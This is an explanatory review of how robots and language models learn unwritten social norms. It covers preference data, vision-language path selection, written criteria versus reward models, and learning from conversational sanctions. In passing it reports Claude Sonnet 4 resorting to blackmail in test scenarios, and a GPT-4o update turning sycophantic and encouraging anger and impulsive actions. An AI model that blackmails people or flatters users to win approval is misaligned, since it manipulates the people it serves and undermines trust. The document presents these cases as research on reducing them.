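Seneviratne and colleagues collected opinions about counterfactual paths, which the robot could have taken but did not. For each of about 188,000 SCAND images, they drew four paths: the recorded one, two copies rotated left and right, and a longer or shorter one, usually towards the side an annotator thought better. Eight annotators picked the safer or more appropriate path from each pair. This produced 1.1 million comparisons, and annotators who judged the same scene agreed 79% of the time.

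The simplest use of these choices is to have the robot imitate the winning path instead of the recorded one. The other is to train a reward model, which predicts which of two outputs people will prefer. It gives each path a score R, and the difference between two scores sets the predicted chance that people prefer path A to path B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

Two paths with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises a path's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the annotators' choices. The navigation model then learns to produce high-scoring paths, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. On new scenes, the reward model picked the preferred path 83% of the time. Many of its errors may be cases where people would also disagree.

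The researchers then tested three navigation models on a four-legged robot among obstacles and pedestrians, with 45 runs for each kind of training. The robot reached its goal in 9 runs after imitating recorded paths, 22 after imitating winning paths and 25 after training with the reward model. Collisions and safety interventions fell from about one per run with the first kind of training to one in every two runs with the second and one in every five with the third.

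Choosing between paths lets annotators show a preference they might be unable to explain, and lets them reject what the operator did. But the label does not record whether they chose a path because it was safer or more polite. The researchers discarded comparisons in which an annotator marked both paths as bad, although that answer is also evidence about the norm. And the annotators judged paths drawn on an image, without a robot coming towards them.

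Wang, Wu and colleagues cite this work, but their counterfactuals change the scene instead of the path and need no human labels. They trained OmniVLA on 26,663 pairs of edited and unedited images, penalising it whenever its path did not give a person at least 15 centimetres more room than an object in the same place. Its accuracy at treating people and objects differently rose from 53% to 93%, and further training on recordings that led up to near-collisions helped cut near-collisions by 86%.

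However, it gave people only 4.5 centimetres of extra room on average, which a pedestrian would hardly notice. The researchers also wrote the rule that people deserve more room than bins, setting it as a margin in centimetres. Unlike the annotators' choices, this training could not reveal a norm the researchers had not already thought of.

### Asking a model which path is polite

Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, wanted a robot to handle situations that distance alone does not describe. Their system works in five steps:

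1. The robot tracks people with a camera and a laser scanner, and predicts where they might walk over the next 2.4 seconds.
2. It marks obstacles and likely human positions on a map, giving less weight to positions further in the future.
3. A search algorithm plans routes to the goal through various points in the area ahead, which produces detours as well as the shortest route. The system groups similar routes and keeps three to six.
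4. It draws these routes on the camera image and numbers them. A vision-language model describes each one in a sentence, chooses one and gives a reason.
5. The robot follows the available route closest to the chosen one, while a faster controller avoids collisions.

The last step is necessary because these models are slow. Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao (2026), in *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation*, put their delays at hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds, but a robot among people typically has to update its movements about ten times a second.

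Some of the robot's polite behavior comes from a geometric step that runs before the model chooses a route. In a separate test on ten scenes, 39% of the sampled routes cut through a group of people when the system made no predictions, compared with 9% when it predicted 2.4 seconds ahead. The geometric step can also discard the best route, so that the model cannot choose it.

Fang and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged paths well but too slowly. They therefore had it choose paths in 4,851 SCAND images and trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5, on its choices and reasons. The instructions asked for a path that followed "common social conventions that most people obey daily". Unlike CHOP, which used annotators' own judgement, this system relies on what GPT-4o learned about conventions from its training data. Those conventions include ones about ladders and photographs, which distance rules don't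 cover, but not the customs of a particular hospital or the wishes of the person in front of the robot.

The researchers had first checked a vision-language model against people. Fifty-four participants each chose among three or four paths drawn on images, and in most images the path people favoured was among the model's top two choices. This is weak evidence, because two paths picked at random would include the most popular one between half and two-thirds of the time.

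The models' written reasons are not strong evidence of good judgement either. Xiao and Yamasaki (2026) found in *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models* that fine-tuning small models improved their descriptions and reasoning much more than their choice of action. Like the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings, a model may give a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect what produced its choice.

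### The four tests

Fang and colleagues tested the system on Spot, a four-legged robot, in four staged situations. They decided in advance what the robot should do in each, and marked out a "social zone" it should not enter.

| Situation | Expected behaviour | Social zone |
|---|---|---|
| A person on a ladder wipes a glass wall | take a wide detour | a square 1.8 m across |
| Two people walk and talk, with a third walking alone | do not pass between the talkers | the space between them |
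| One person photographs another | do not cross the line of sight | the space between them |
| People queue at a vending machine | do not cut in | the space between people in the queue |

The system never entered a social zone in any of the four situations. The table compares it with five other systems in the first two situations, using averages of three trials. "Too close" means within 25 centimetres of a person.

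| System | Ladder: time to goal | Ladder: too close | Ladder: in zone | Talkers: time to goal | Talkers: too close | Talkers: in zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path selection (Fang and colleagues) | 28 s | 0 s | 0 s | 28 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| GSON (uses a vision-language model to find groups) | 30 s | 0 s | 8.3 s | 38 s | 0 s | 1.4 s |
| VLM-Social-Nav (uses one to score immediate actions) | 32 s | 0 s | 0.7 s | not reached | 5.0 s | 0 s |
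| ViNT (imitation) | 46 s | 0 s | 12.3 s | 47 s | 1.5 s | 1.4 s |
| G-MPC (predicts how groups move) | 55 s | 0 s | 8.4 s | 68 s | 1.7 s | 2.6 s |
| AttnGraph-RL (reinforcement learning) | 29 s | 3.8 s | 5.7 s | not reached | 0.2 s | 0 s |

Path selection did best overall, but three trials per situation are too few to show how often it would fail. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the model receives only the current image, so it can miss a queue that extends out of view, and that it can make mistakes when several activities happen at once.

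### Grading etiquette with a distance rule

The measure of personal space is a written distance rule, the kind the system was meant to go beyond. In the ladder test, four of the five other systems got a perfect score on this measure, including ViNT, which spent 12 seconds where the worker could have fallen on the robot. The 25-centimetre threshold is also very lenient. It is well inside Hall's intimate zone, so a robot could pass everyone at 30 centimetres and still get a perfect score.

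The social zones are better at detecting rudeness, but they are also rules that the researchers wrote, with boundaries on the floor. They miss some rude behavior: VLM-Social-Nav got a perfect zone score among people talking even though it blocked a pedestrian by stopping and turning on the spot. And if a photographer waved the robot through, going through would still count as an intrusion.

One system followed four different rules without anyone programming a rule about ladders or queues. But the researchers could state all four, so the tests cannot show whether the system had also learned norms that people follow but cannot state.

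Fang and colleagues chose situations with widely shared expectations partly to avoid relying on subjective surveys. That is reasonable for comparing six systems, and a distance measure can at least identify a robot that is polite about photographs but nearly hits people. The problem is greater when researchers use the same rule to train and evaluate the robot. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) uses proxemic zones in both its reward and its social score, so a good score mainly shows that the training worked.

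### Vision-language models in place of human judges

If vision-language models judged social situations as people do, they could replace both written rules and surveys. Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this in a university café with a robotic rubbish bin on wheels. Over five days, a researcher sitting in a corner steered the robot towards people 106 times, sometimes deliberately from behind or while they were talking. Two experienced operators then marked on the video when the robot should approach, leave, or wait for a clearer sign.

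The researchers later replayed 30 of the encounters to an automated system. A small detector looked for moments when someone turned their head towards the robot, or when the robot came within 1.2 metres of someone who had not done so. Gemini 2.5 Flash then analysed each clip five times, each time describing the person's behaviour and choosing an action. An expert who had helped label the videos judged its answers.

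| What the expert judged | Correct |
|---|---|
| Action when the robot came close without a glance | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Action after a glance | 79 or 80 of 108 (73–74%), depending on the method |
| Description of the behaviour after a glance | 65 of 108 (60%) |

The model did best in the clips with few subtle cues. In others, it missed brief gestures and sometimes described behaviour that didn't occur. Five invented behaviours remained in the final descriptions when it resolved contradictions between its five analyses by rechecking the video, compared with one when it took a majority vote. In at least 14 clips, it chose the right action despite a wrong description.

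The 74% figure is hard to judge because Bu and colleagues did not compare the model's choices with those of a simple rule. Of the 106 original approaches, 64 ended with the robot leaving because people showed no interest, so a robot that always left might do fairly well. The human standard was also uncertain, because when someone did not seem to have noticed the robot, some operators held back while others kept approaching until there was no space left.

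The study gives clearer evidence about when to consult the model. A rule based only on being within 1.2 metres picked the right moment for 18 of 53 people, while the detector that also used head movements picked it for 43.

In *SocialNav-SUB*, Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked several models 4,968 questions about 60 SCAND scenes, including where people were going and whether they were responding to the robot. The best model agreed with people less often than a simple rule-based program did. Newer models may do better, but the scoring method remains useful because people often disagreed, which a single correct label would hide. A model's score on a question is the share of people who gave the same answer as the model, divided by the share who gave the most common answer. If three of five people say "yes" and two say "no", "yes" scores 1 and "no" scores two-thirds. If all five say "yes",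 "no" scores zero.

### Asking the people who meet the robot

Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues respond to the problem of grading by distance in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023; journal version 2025). They regard ratings from people who experience the robot directly as the gold standard, and use calculated measures mainly to prepare for them. Measuring collisions, distances and travel times can rule out bad systems in simulation and confirm that a polite robot still reaches its goal. They suggest a personal-space threshold of 0.5 metres, twice that in the etiquette tests, and ask researchers to adapt such thresholds to the situation and report them.

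The guidelines recommend that, once the robot is reliable, researchers use questionnaires already tested for reliability and validity. One example question is "How safe was the robot's motion?", answered on a scale from "unsafe" to "safe" or with "not applicable". They also list comfort, legibility (whether people can tell what the robot is trying to do) and politeness among the principles to evaluate. Karwowski, Szynkiewicz and Niewiadomska-Szynkiewicz (2024), in *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, object that such terms are too loosely defined to show whether a robot complies with them. Validation should help, but researchers still have to decide what each question is about.

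Researchers' choice of participants also matters. Francis and colleagues describe robots that rarely hit anyone on the development team but collided with visitors. The developers had probably learned, without realising it, to keep out of the robots' way, and this tacit norm hid the fault.

Surveys are expensive, so the guidelines encourage researchers to look for calculated measures that match people's ratings. In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) had 70 people rate animations of 24 robot runs. Measures of distance from people correlated with ratings of friendliness and unobtrusiveness, but the available measures captured smoothness poorly.

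Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, trained a neural network on ratings of 4,402 mostly simulated robot trajectories. Its scores correlated at 0.80 with people's ratings of new trajectories, compared with 0.01 for the minimum distance to a person. But the 0.01 figure measures only how well a straight line fits. When the researchers compared rankings instead, the correlation for distance was 0.40, as one might expect if extra room helps up to a point and then stops mattering.

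The network can also account for the robot's task. It penalised high speed more when the robot was carrying samples of a deadly virus than when it was fetching a fire extinguisher, and it allowed closer passes for the extinguisher task. But its raters, like Trepella's, only watched the robot from above.

Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues also excluded raters who contradicted themselves and six whose scores differed too much from the group average. Removing the inconsistent raters makes sense because they may have answered carelessly. But someone who consistently disagrees with the majority may be following a different norm, which a robot trained on the remaining ratings would not learn.

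## Preferences that written criteria do not capture in language models

A developer who wants a language model to write good stories or fair reviews has much the same choice as the robot engineers. She can write the norm down as criteria and have another model score each answer against them, or she can collect people's choices between answers and train a reward model to predict them, as the CHOP researchers did with robot paths.

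*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which trained language models on checklist scores, presents checklists as a more interpretable alternative to learning from preferences. If an answer scores badly, the developer can see which items it failed. Choices between answers don't show why one was preferred, but a reward model trained on them might learn part of a tacit norm that no checklist contains. It might also learn anything else that influenced the choices, such as a preference for long answers.

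### Measuring what criteria leave out

Spangher and colleagues measured how well each approach predicts people's preferences. They collected 2.8 million texts that people had accepted, rejected, voted on or given prizes, and defined 42 prediction tasks in coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. Because people made these decisions outside a study, they weren't trying to guess what a researcher wanted, which participants in a stop-distance test may do.

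They divide the preference for a text X into four parts:

P(X) = V(X) + A(X) + T(X) + ε(X)

V is the verifiable part, which a program can check, such as whether a code change passes its tests. A is the articulable part, which a program cannot check but a language model can judge from a written description, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives. T is anything else that people's preferences share, and ε is noise and individual taste.

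Nobody can measure T directly, so the researchers compared three models. The first uses only the results of the programs. The second also uses a language model's scores on written criteria. The third, the full model, learns from the texts themselves and people's decisions about them. The researchers define the articulability gap as the full model's AUC minus the second model's. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

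| What the models predict | Programs only | Programs and criteria | Full model | Share captured by programs and criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes for short stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations of research papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Whether maintainers accept a code change | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
| Upvotes for jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Whether an agency responds to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
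| An editor's annual list of the best flash fiction | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.593 | no gap |

The last column compares how much each model improves on guessing. For short stories, the criteria improve on guessing by 0.165 and the full model by 0.292, so the criteria capture 57% of what the full model can predict. This is not 57% of readers' taste, because the full model predicts that taste far from perfectly.

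The gaps tended to be widest for community votes and narrowest where experts picked a few winners. They also tended to be wider where more people took part in each decision (a correlation of 0.46 across the 28 tasks that had a full model). One would expect this if the missing part were collective tacit knowledge, but votes and citations also depend on who happened to see a text, which has little to do with shared taste.

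### How good could the criteria get?

The comparison would be unfair if the researchers had simply missed some good criteria. They used four automated methods to propose criteria from the texts and decisions, and had a language model revise the wording of each one. They then estimated how much the criteria they had not found might add, using a technique that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed:

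missing value ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

G is the accuracy gained in the latest round of searching, and μ is the share of that round's proposals that were new. If the round raised the AUC by 0.01 and 40% of its proposals were new, the undiscovered criteria should add at most about 0.007, which is the total gain from all later rounds if each gained 40% as much as the one before. The estimate would be too low if a very valuable criterion were hard to find.

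The search for criteria seems to have been thorough for short stories. Increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the fitted curve levels off at 0.668. For other tasks, undiscovered criteria could close the gap with the full model. Criteria predicted which press releases journalists would pick up with an AUC of 0.749, against 0.774 for the full model, but undiscovered criteria could add as much as 0.130. The possible gain also exceeds the gap for conference papers chosen for special presentation and for a television show's favourite jokes.

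A gap can also appear because one set of criteria has to serve several communities. When the researchers pooled posts from four Reddit forums about books and fiction, written criteria predicted moderators' removals with an AUC of only 0.606, compared with 0.889 for the full model. For one of those forums, r/books, criteria alone reached 0.837. The moderators' norms were much easier to put into words one forum at a time. But this does not explain every gap, since fitting separate models to different kinds of short story made almost no difference.

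### Choosing texts by each score

If the developer used the criteria as a reward, her model would learn to write whatever scores well on them. Spangher and colleagues tested which texts each score would select, but they did not use the scores as a reward to train a model.

The first test used groups of texts from which people had already chosen, such as several answers to one question. The full model's top pick matched people's choice more often than the criteria's top pick did, by 17 percentage points for citations and 6 for short stories. The full model did better in 13 of 16 tasks. When the two top picks for citations differed, the full model's was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria's.

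The second test used answers written by language models. For one story prompt about a necromancer, the top answer by the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice, with a lot of dialogue and rising tension. The full model's top answer was a quiet first-person account with no dialogue. On average, the full model's top answer ranked at about the 70th percentile by the criteria, while the criteria's top answer ranked at only about the 60th percentile by the full model.

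Spangher and colleagues interpret this as a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. The evidence for this is weaker than in the first test, because no people judged these stories. The full model can also learn much of what the criteria measure, so the stories it rates highest should meet the criteria fairly well even if its other preferences are mistaken. To find out whether training on criteria makes writing worse, researchers would have to train models on each score and ask readers to compare the results.

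### Does a gap mean that the preference is tacit?

The full model may do better because it has learned preferences nobody would want in the criteria. For example, grammatical errors and unidiomatic English helped predict whether a conference accepted a paper. A reward model trained on those decisions could learn to mark down authors writing in a second language. That would widen the gap between the full model and the criteria, even though a reviewer with this preference may be quite able to describe it.

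The texts can also contain accidental clues. In an early version of the flash-fiction data, a simple word-based classifier predicted the editor's choices with an AUC of 0.80. Most of that came from how the researchers had collected the stories, taking the winners from live websites where possible and the rest from an archive. When they took every story from the archive, the AUC fell to 0.54.

The researchers therefore looked for features that predict decisions without reflecting quality. They scrambled the words of each text to see whether a feature still predicted decisions, which would suggest that it measured length, vocabulary or formatting. They also compared texts of similar length, date or topic, and had a language model judge whether each remaining feature was related to quality. To correct for features that were not, they compared texts that matched on these features, deleted the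 material that produced them, or statistically removed their effect from the models' scores.

After this last correction, the full model stayed ahead of the criteria in only three of the 13 tasks checked. Its lead was clear for short stories (0.737) and citations (0.773), but only 0.005 in the third task. For conference acceptance, its score fell from 0.777 to 0.654, slightly below the criteria's 0.668.

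Spangher and colleagues call the other ten results uninformative because the correction also removes genuine quality. A longer story, for example, may be better partly because it has room to develop its characters. This defence of the method is reasonable, but it means the check cannot distinguish an unstated preference from a superficial cue in those ten tasks. The evidence is stronger for short stories, where adding the full model's score to both the criteria and the suspicious features still raised the AUC by 0.099.

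The criteria might also be badly written. The researchers estimate that further rewording would add at most 0.05 to the AUC, and that using an ideal model as judge would add at most 0.031. But no expert wrote criteria for the study, and other work suggests that this could matter. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found that general criteria written by people predicted preferences between reports little better than chance, while criteria generated for each question did much better. In *C2* (2026), a reward model became less accurate when it used criteria it had written itself.

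Two people also read the texts on which the full model and the criteria differed most. They noticed clear writing, twists and novelty, all qualities that can be named. Part of the difficulty may therefore be getting a language model to recognise them, although criteria based on the readers' observations did little to narrow the gap.

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model answered 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Fifty-one lawyers then judged the answers, sometimes by choosing between two and sometimes by scoring each against criteria that legal experts had written. The lawyers favoured the better answer 67% of the time when choosing, but only 54% of the time when scoring. Choosing took about two minutes per judgement, compared with nearly five for scoring.

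The lawyers' choices may partly reflect answer length rather than qualities they could not put into words, because the better answers were usually longer. When Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer in 300 further comparisons, they estimated that about 66% of the choices' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that share, the choices would have favoured the better answer about 56% of the time, hardly more often than the scores did. This does not show that the lawyers were biased, since length may be part of good legal work and may have influenced the scores too.

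The researchers had also produced the three levels of quality using written instructions about six attributes, including precision and depth of analysis. The criteria in this study therefore failed to capture a standard that somebody had already put into words, and better criteria might have recovered it.

### Passing a concept from one model to another

The preference study asks how much written criteria predict. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, ask whether one language model can convey a concept to another at all. Their test has three steps:

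1. A sender model receives a description of a concept, such as "the joke ends with a surprise", and labels a set of texts "yes" or "no".
2. A receiver model sees the texts and labels, but not the description, and writes a description that would produce the same labels.
3. The sender applies both descriptions to new texts, and the researchers measure how well the two sets of labels agree.

If the receiver's labels match the sender's on new texts, the receiver has worked out a usable version of the rule. That rule may not be the intended one, because a sender that learned to pick out long texts instead of surprising ones could still pass on its rule perfectly.

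The researchers improved the sender's description by adding short phrases and keeping those that helped. They estimated the value of phrases they had not found using much the same method as for the missing criteria. They then repeated the test with 14 models of different sizes from five families and plotted agreement against each model's general ability.

For each concept, the researchers fitted a straight line and an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. A concept counts as having reached a limit if the S-shaped curve fits better and the whole plausible range for its ceiling lies below a set standard. That standard is the agreement the three best models reached on simple rules that a program can check, such as "the text contains a question mark".

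| Result | Concepts (of 1,270) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the standard | 321 | a joke's set-up and punchline |
| Still improving with better models | 884 | whether a story's invented world is coherent |
| Levelled off below the standard | 65 | comic voice |

The 65 concepts are about 5% of the 1,270. According to the paper, they primarily concern the identity and social group of writers and readers, such as a community's in-jokes or a persona that a writer keeps up across many works. That category is unusually common among the 65, but it includes only about 15 of them (23%). Another 15% depend on other things outside the text. The sorting of individual concepts is also uncertain. When the researchers resampled their data, 163 of the 1,270 concepts had less than a 60% chance of staying in the same group. Some of the 884 might also level off with models stronger than the 14 tested.

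The limit does not seem to come from inconsistent labels, because the models labelled the 65 concepts as reliably as the others. Giving the receiver 90 labelled texts instead of 30 did not help. All 65 concepts also stayed below the standard with GPT-5.6, a much stronger model than the original 14.

Spangher and colleagues also considered whether the models knew these concepts but could not state them, like the visitor who can stop a robot at the right distance but cannot say what that distance is. For 449 concepts, they added two "yes" and two "no" examples to the sender's description. This noticeably improved agreement for just over 40 concepts with each of two models, but only four concepts improved with both, about the number expected by chance.

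The receiver might still have lost whatever the examples conveyed when it turned the labels into a description, so the researchers let it include examples in its own message too. The results got worse. This is evidence against hidden knowledge that a few examples could bring out, but it doesn't rule out knowledge that would appear in another way. For instance, the researchers did not train a receiver on thousands of people's choices, as they did in the preference study.

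People may do better with many of these concepts. The researchers found earlier studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65 concepts, and people agreed moderately or well on 28 of them. But those people often had more information. In one study, trained coders recognised parody in television scenes, where they could presumably see the performance as well as hear the words. Coders also usually work from written instructions, so their agreement may show that people can convey these concepts in words, at least to other people.

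A concept that models cannot convey may also matter little to the preference a developer wants to predict. Several of the 65 concepts concern humour, yet written criteria captured 85% of what the full model could predict about upvotes for jokes.

### A constitution that gives reasons

A developer can also write more than a checklist. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values the company wants its general-access Claude models to have. The previous version was a list of standalone principles. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, gives the example of choosing the least racist or sexist response. The new version mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways.

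Anthropic argues that a model needs to understand the reasons to use good judgement in situations no rule anticipated. The company keeps firm rules for a few especially dangerous cases, such as serious help with a biological weapon, because rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test. It uses the document in training, where Claude helps by writing example conversations and ranking possible responses, so the written account also produces preference data of the kind a reward model learns from.

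Some evidence suggests that including reasons in training examples helps. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations where it could achieve its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmail, and it did so 22% of the time. After training on about 10,000 similar cases in which the assistant behaved well, the rate fell to 15%. When the training responses also discussed the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The results were similar when every set of training examples was the same size.

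However, this experiment compared good examples with more or less reasoning, not a list of rules with the same rules and their reasons. Kutasov and colleagues also cut a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, but documents that only listed the rules might have helped too. And almost anyone can say that blackmail is wrong, so neither result shows whether explanations can convey a norm that people find hard to state.

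A direct test would train one copy of a model on the rules alone, a second on the rules with their reasons, and a third on the rules with each reason attached to the wrong rule. The third copy would help check whether any benefit came simply from more text. People who follow the norm would then judge the models' decisions in new situations without knowing which model had made them.

The situations should be ones the rules handle badly. Suppose the rule is that a robot must stay 1.2 metres from people, because they dislike it coming closer than its task requires. A model that had learned only the rule would stop the robot at 1.2 metres even when it was bringing someone the remote control, while a model that had learned the reason should bring the robot within reach. If people consistently preferred the second model's decisions in cases like this, and the third model did no better than the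 first, the explanations would have conveyed more than the rules.

That would still not show that they had conveyed everything. A fourth copy could learn from people's choices in similar situations, with the same checks for length and other superficial cues. If people preferred its decisions to the second model's, the explanations had probably left something out. The researchers could then show the writers where the two models differed and ask them to try again. If the new explanations closed the gap, the writers could state the missing part but had not thought to.

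## Learning conversational norms from other people's reactions

Most groups never write down or explain their norms, so a newcomer has to work them out from how people react. Someone who posts a long, earnest message in a group chat may get no reply. Sociologists call reactions like this sanctions, because they penalise a person for breaking a norm. A language model in the chat could try to learn from the same silence, but the silence would not show whether the message was too long, too earnest or just badly timed.

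### What a silence rules out

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) describes sanctions as signals that carry little information. People usually go quiet, avoid the offender, look disapproving or stop cooperating, and they rarely name the rule. Many norms, such as dress codes and greetings, are also arbitrary, so a newcomer can't deduce them from what would benefit the group.

Suppose a group enforces one of 48 possible norms, and a newcomer's first message satisfies five of them. If the group answers, she has narrowed the list to five. If it ignores her, she can rule out only those five, and 43 remain. Even if each of her messages satisfied about half of the remaining norms, she could need six messages to find the right one. This also assumes that people ignore a message only when it breaks the norm, and not because they are away.

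Wynn and colleagues argue that models should learn a community's norms by watching it and taking part, because norms differ too much between groups and change too fast for training data to capture. They call this ability normative competence.

### A debate with a hidden rule

To test this, the researchers had two AI agents discuss difficult exam questions while following a rule that a third agent, the newcomer, did not know. If the newcomer's message followed the rule, the others shared their reasoning, which helped it answer correctly. Otherwise, they replied only "No response." In some rounds the newcomer only watched. The researchers used 48 rules that were unlikely to appear as social norms in a model's training data, such as including a smiley, writing fewer than 30 words, or replacing "therefore" with the invented word "plok".

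The newcomer could not learn the rule from a record of the last ten debates alone, even when the researchers used a leading model. So they added a step that rewrote each message before the newcomer sent it, and tried four versions. The simplest edited the message to resemble the other agents' messages. The second wrote down the rule it inferred and then applied it. The third also compared accepted messages with rejected ones, and the fourth estimated what each of the other agents thought the rule was.

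The simplest version did best overall, following the rule about 61% of the time. The second followed it 63% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model tested for this step, but only 12% and 6% of the time with two others. When a model described the rule wrongly, it applied the wrong rule. Imitation avoided this problem because it didn't involve describing the rule.

Some failures probably had little to do with learning the norm. Models followed rules about inserting a symbol or phrase 61% of the time, but rules that required an exact count only 17% of the time. A model could learn that it must use a word exactly twice and still miscount. One model began its messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when the rule required it, but with "zorbax" only 2% of the time, although the two rules differ only in the nonsense word.

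In the more revealing test, the other agents had personal habits that nobody enforced. In one case, the rule was to include a particular symbol, but a model inferred that a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish" were also required. Models that followed the true rule more often also copied more of the habits. Comparing accepted and rejected messages reduced the copying somewhat but did not stop it.

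A newcomer could often tell a habit from a rule by comparing the agents that get answers. If one writes in lowercase and another uses exclamation marks, neither habit is compulsory. The newcomer could also drop one habit at a time and see whether other agents still reply. If it copies everything, it gets a reply but doesn't learn which habits were necessary.

Copying everything is reasonable when it has no downside, so the researchers limited messages to 200 words and introduced habits that used up space, such as opening with a sonnet. Children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside. The models apparently kept copying, and with Gemma 4 31B both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half.

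The experiment covered only one newcomer at a time, stable rules and one set of questions. It was easier than real life because the other agents ignored the newcomer only when it broke the rule. But it was also harder, because real norms are seldom as strange as "plok" and a model could use what it already knows about similar groups.

### Sanctions in a group chat

*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) tested more familiar norms. Each model joined a simulated group chat with three or four other members, all played by Gemini 3 Flash. These members followed a norm that the model was not told about. The 14 norms came in opposing pairs. For example, one group expected people to answer bad news with dark jokes, and another expected sympathy. The model could send a message, add an emoji reaction or do nothing.

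If the model broke the norm, the others responded with one of six sanctions: disapproving emojis, silence, an oblique remark, a direct rebuke, a change of subject or mocking imitation. Gemini 3 Flash then judged from the transcript whether the model had backed down within three turns, for instance by apologising or changing its style.

In one conversation among colleagues about a software fault, the norm was to answer simple factual questions in a word or a line. When asked whether the test system was passing its address checks, Claude Opus 4.7, playing an engineer called Julian, replied that the test system would not catch the fault and explained why. A colleague then said she would run another set of tests, which the judge counted as ignoring Julian's overlong answer. Julian then reported the cause of the fault in one line, which the judge counted as a repair.

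The sanction is hard to see without knowing the script. The colleague's message was a sensible next step, and Julian's "repair" was 20 words, compared with 15 for the answer that broke the norm. Julian may simply have found the cause and reported it.

The table gives the results for 1,000 conversations per model. The last column shows whether models that had seen more examples of the norm before first breaking it went on to break it less often. A correlation of −1 would be the strongest possible sign of this, and 0 would mean no relationship.

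| Model | Backed down after a sanction | Correlation between earlier examples and later breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% | −0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9% | −0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.7% | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.3% | −0.02 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6% | 0.01 |

Only the first two correlations were statistically significant. They could partly reflect some norms being easier to learn, since a model will tend to break an easy norm late, after many examples, and rarely afterwards. But that should affect the other four models too, so the difference between models probably reflects some real learning.

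The repair rates are harder to interpret. Almost every breach drew a sanction, so we cannot tell how often a model would have changed its style without one. Models changed their style most often after a direct rebuke (80%) and least often after mockery (61%), which suggests that they missed some of the irony.

A model's usual style also affected how competent it looked. On average, the models complied 99% of the time in groups that used first names and casual address, but only 64% of the time in groups that expected formal address. Someone who tested a model only in casual groups might conclude that it had learned a norm when it was just behaving as usual.

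### A model that users liked too much

In both experiments, researchers knew the norm and could check whether the model had learned it. Companies that train chatbots on users' reactions have no known norm to check against. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, updated its GPT-4o model and made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also encouraged anger and impulsive actions.

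OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write responses, scoring those responses with several reward signals, and making high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

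The company did not give the weights, but invented scores show how this can happen:

| Response | Main score | Thumbs score | Total with weights of 80% and 20% | Total with weights of 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The frank response ranks above the other one with the first weights and below it with the second, although neither response has changed and the thumbs score may accurately measure what users like.

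Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests, run without live users, generally looked good, as did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and its A/B tests include thumbs ratings. If ratings favour flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will tend to do well in an A/B test that relies on them.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. These testers know the company's written guidelines well and spend a lot of time with each new model. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of their unease, despite the good results. It launched the update and later said that this "was the wrong call".

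The norm against sycophancy was not tacit, because the guidelines already discouraged it. But the testers, like the visitor in the corridor, apparently noticed a problem before anyone had named it. One correct hunch doesn't show that such hunches are reliable. Testers may also feel uneasy about updates that turn out well, and OpenAI does not say how often this happens. The newsletter Interconnects AI notes that it can be very hard to identify what is wrong with an odd model, and that relying on such judgements feels risky.

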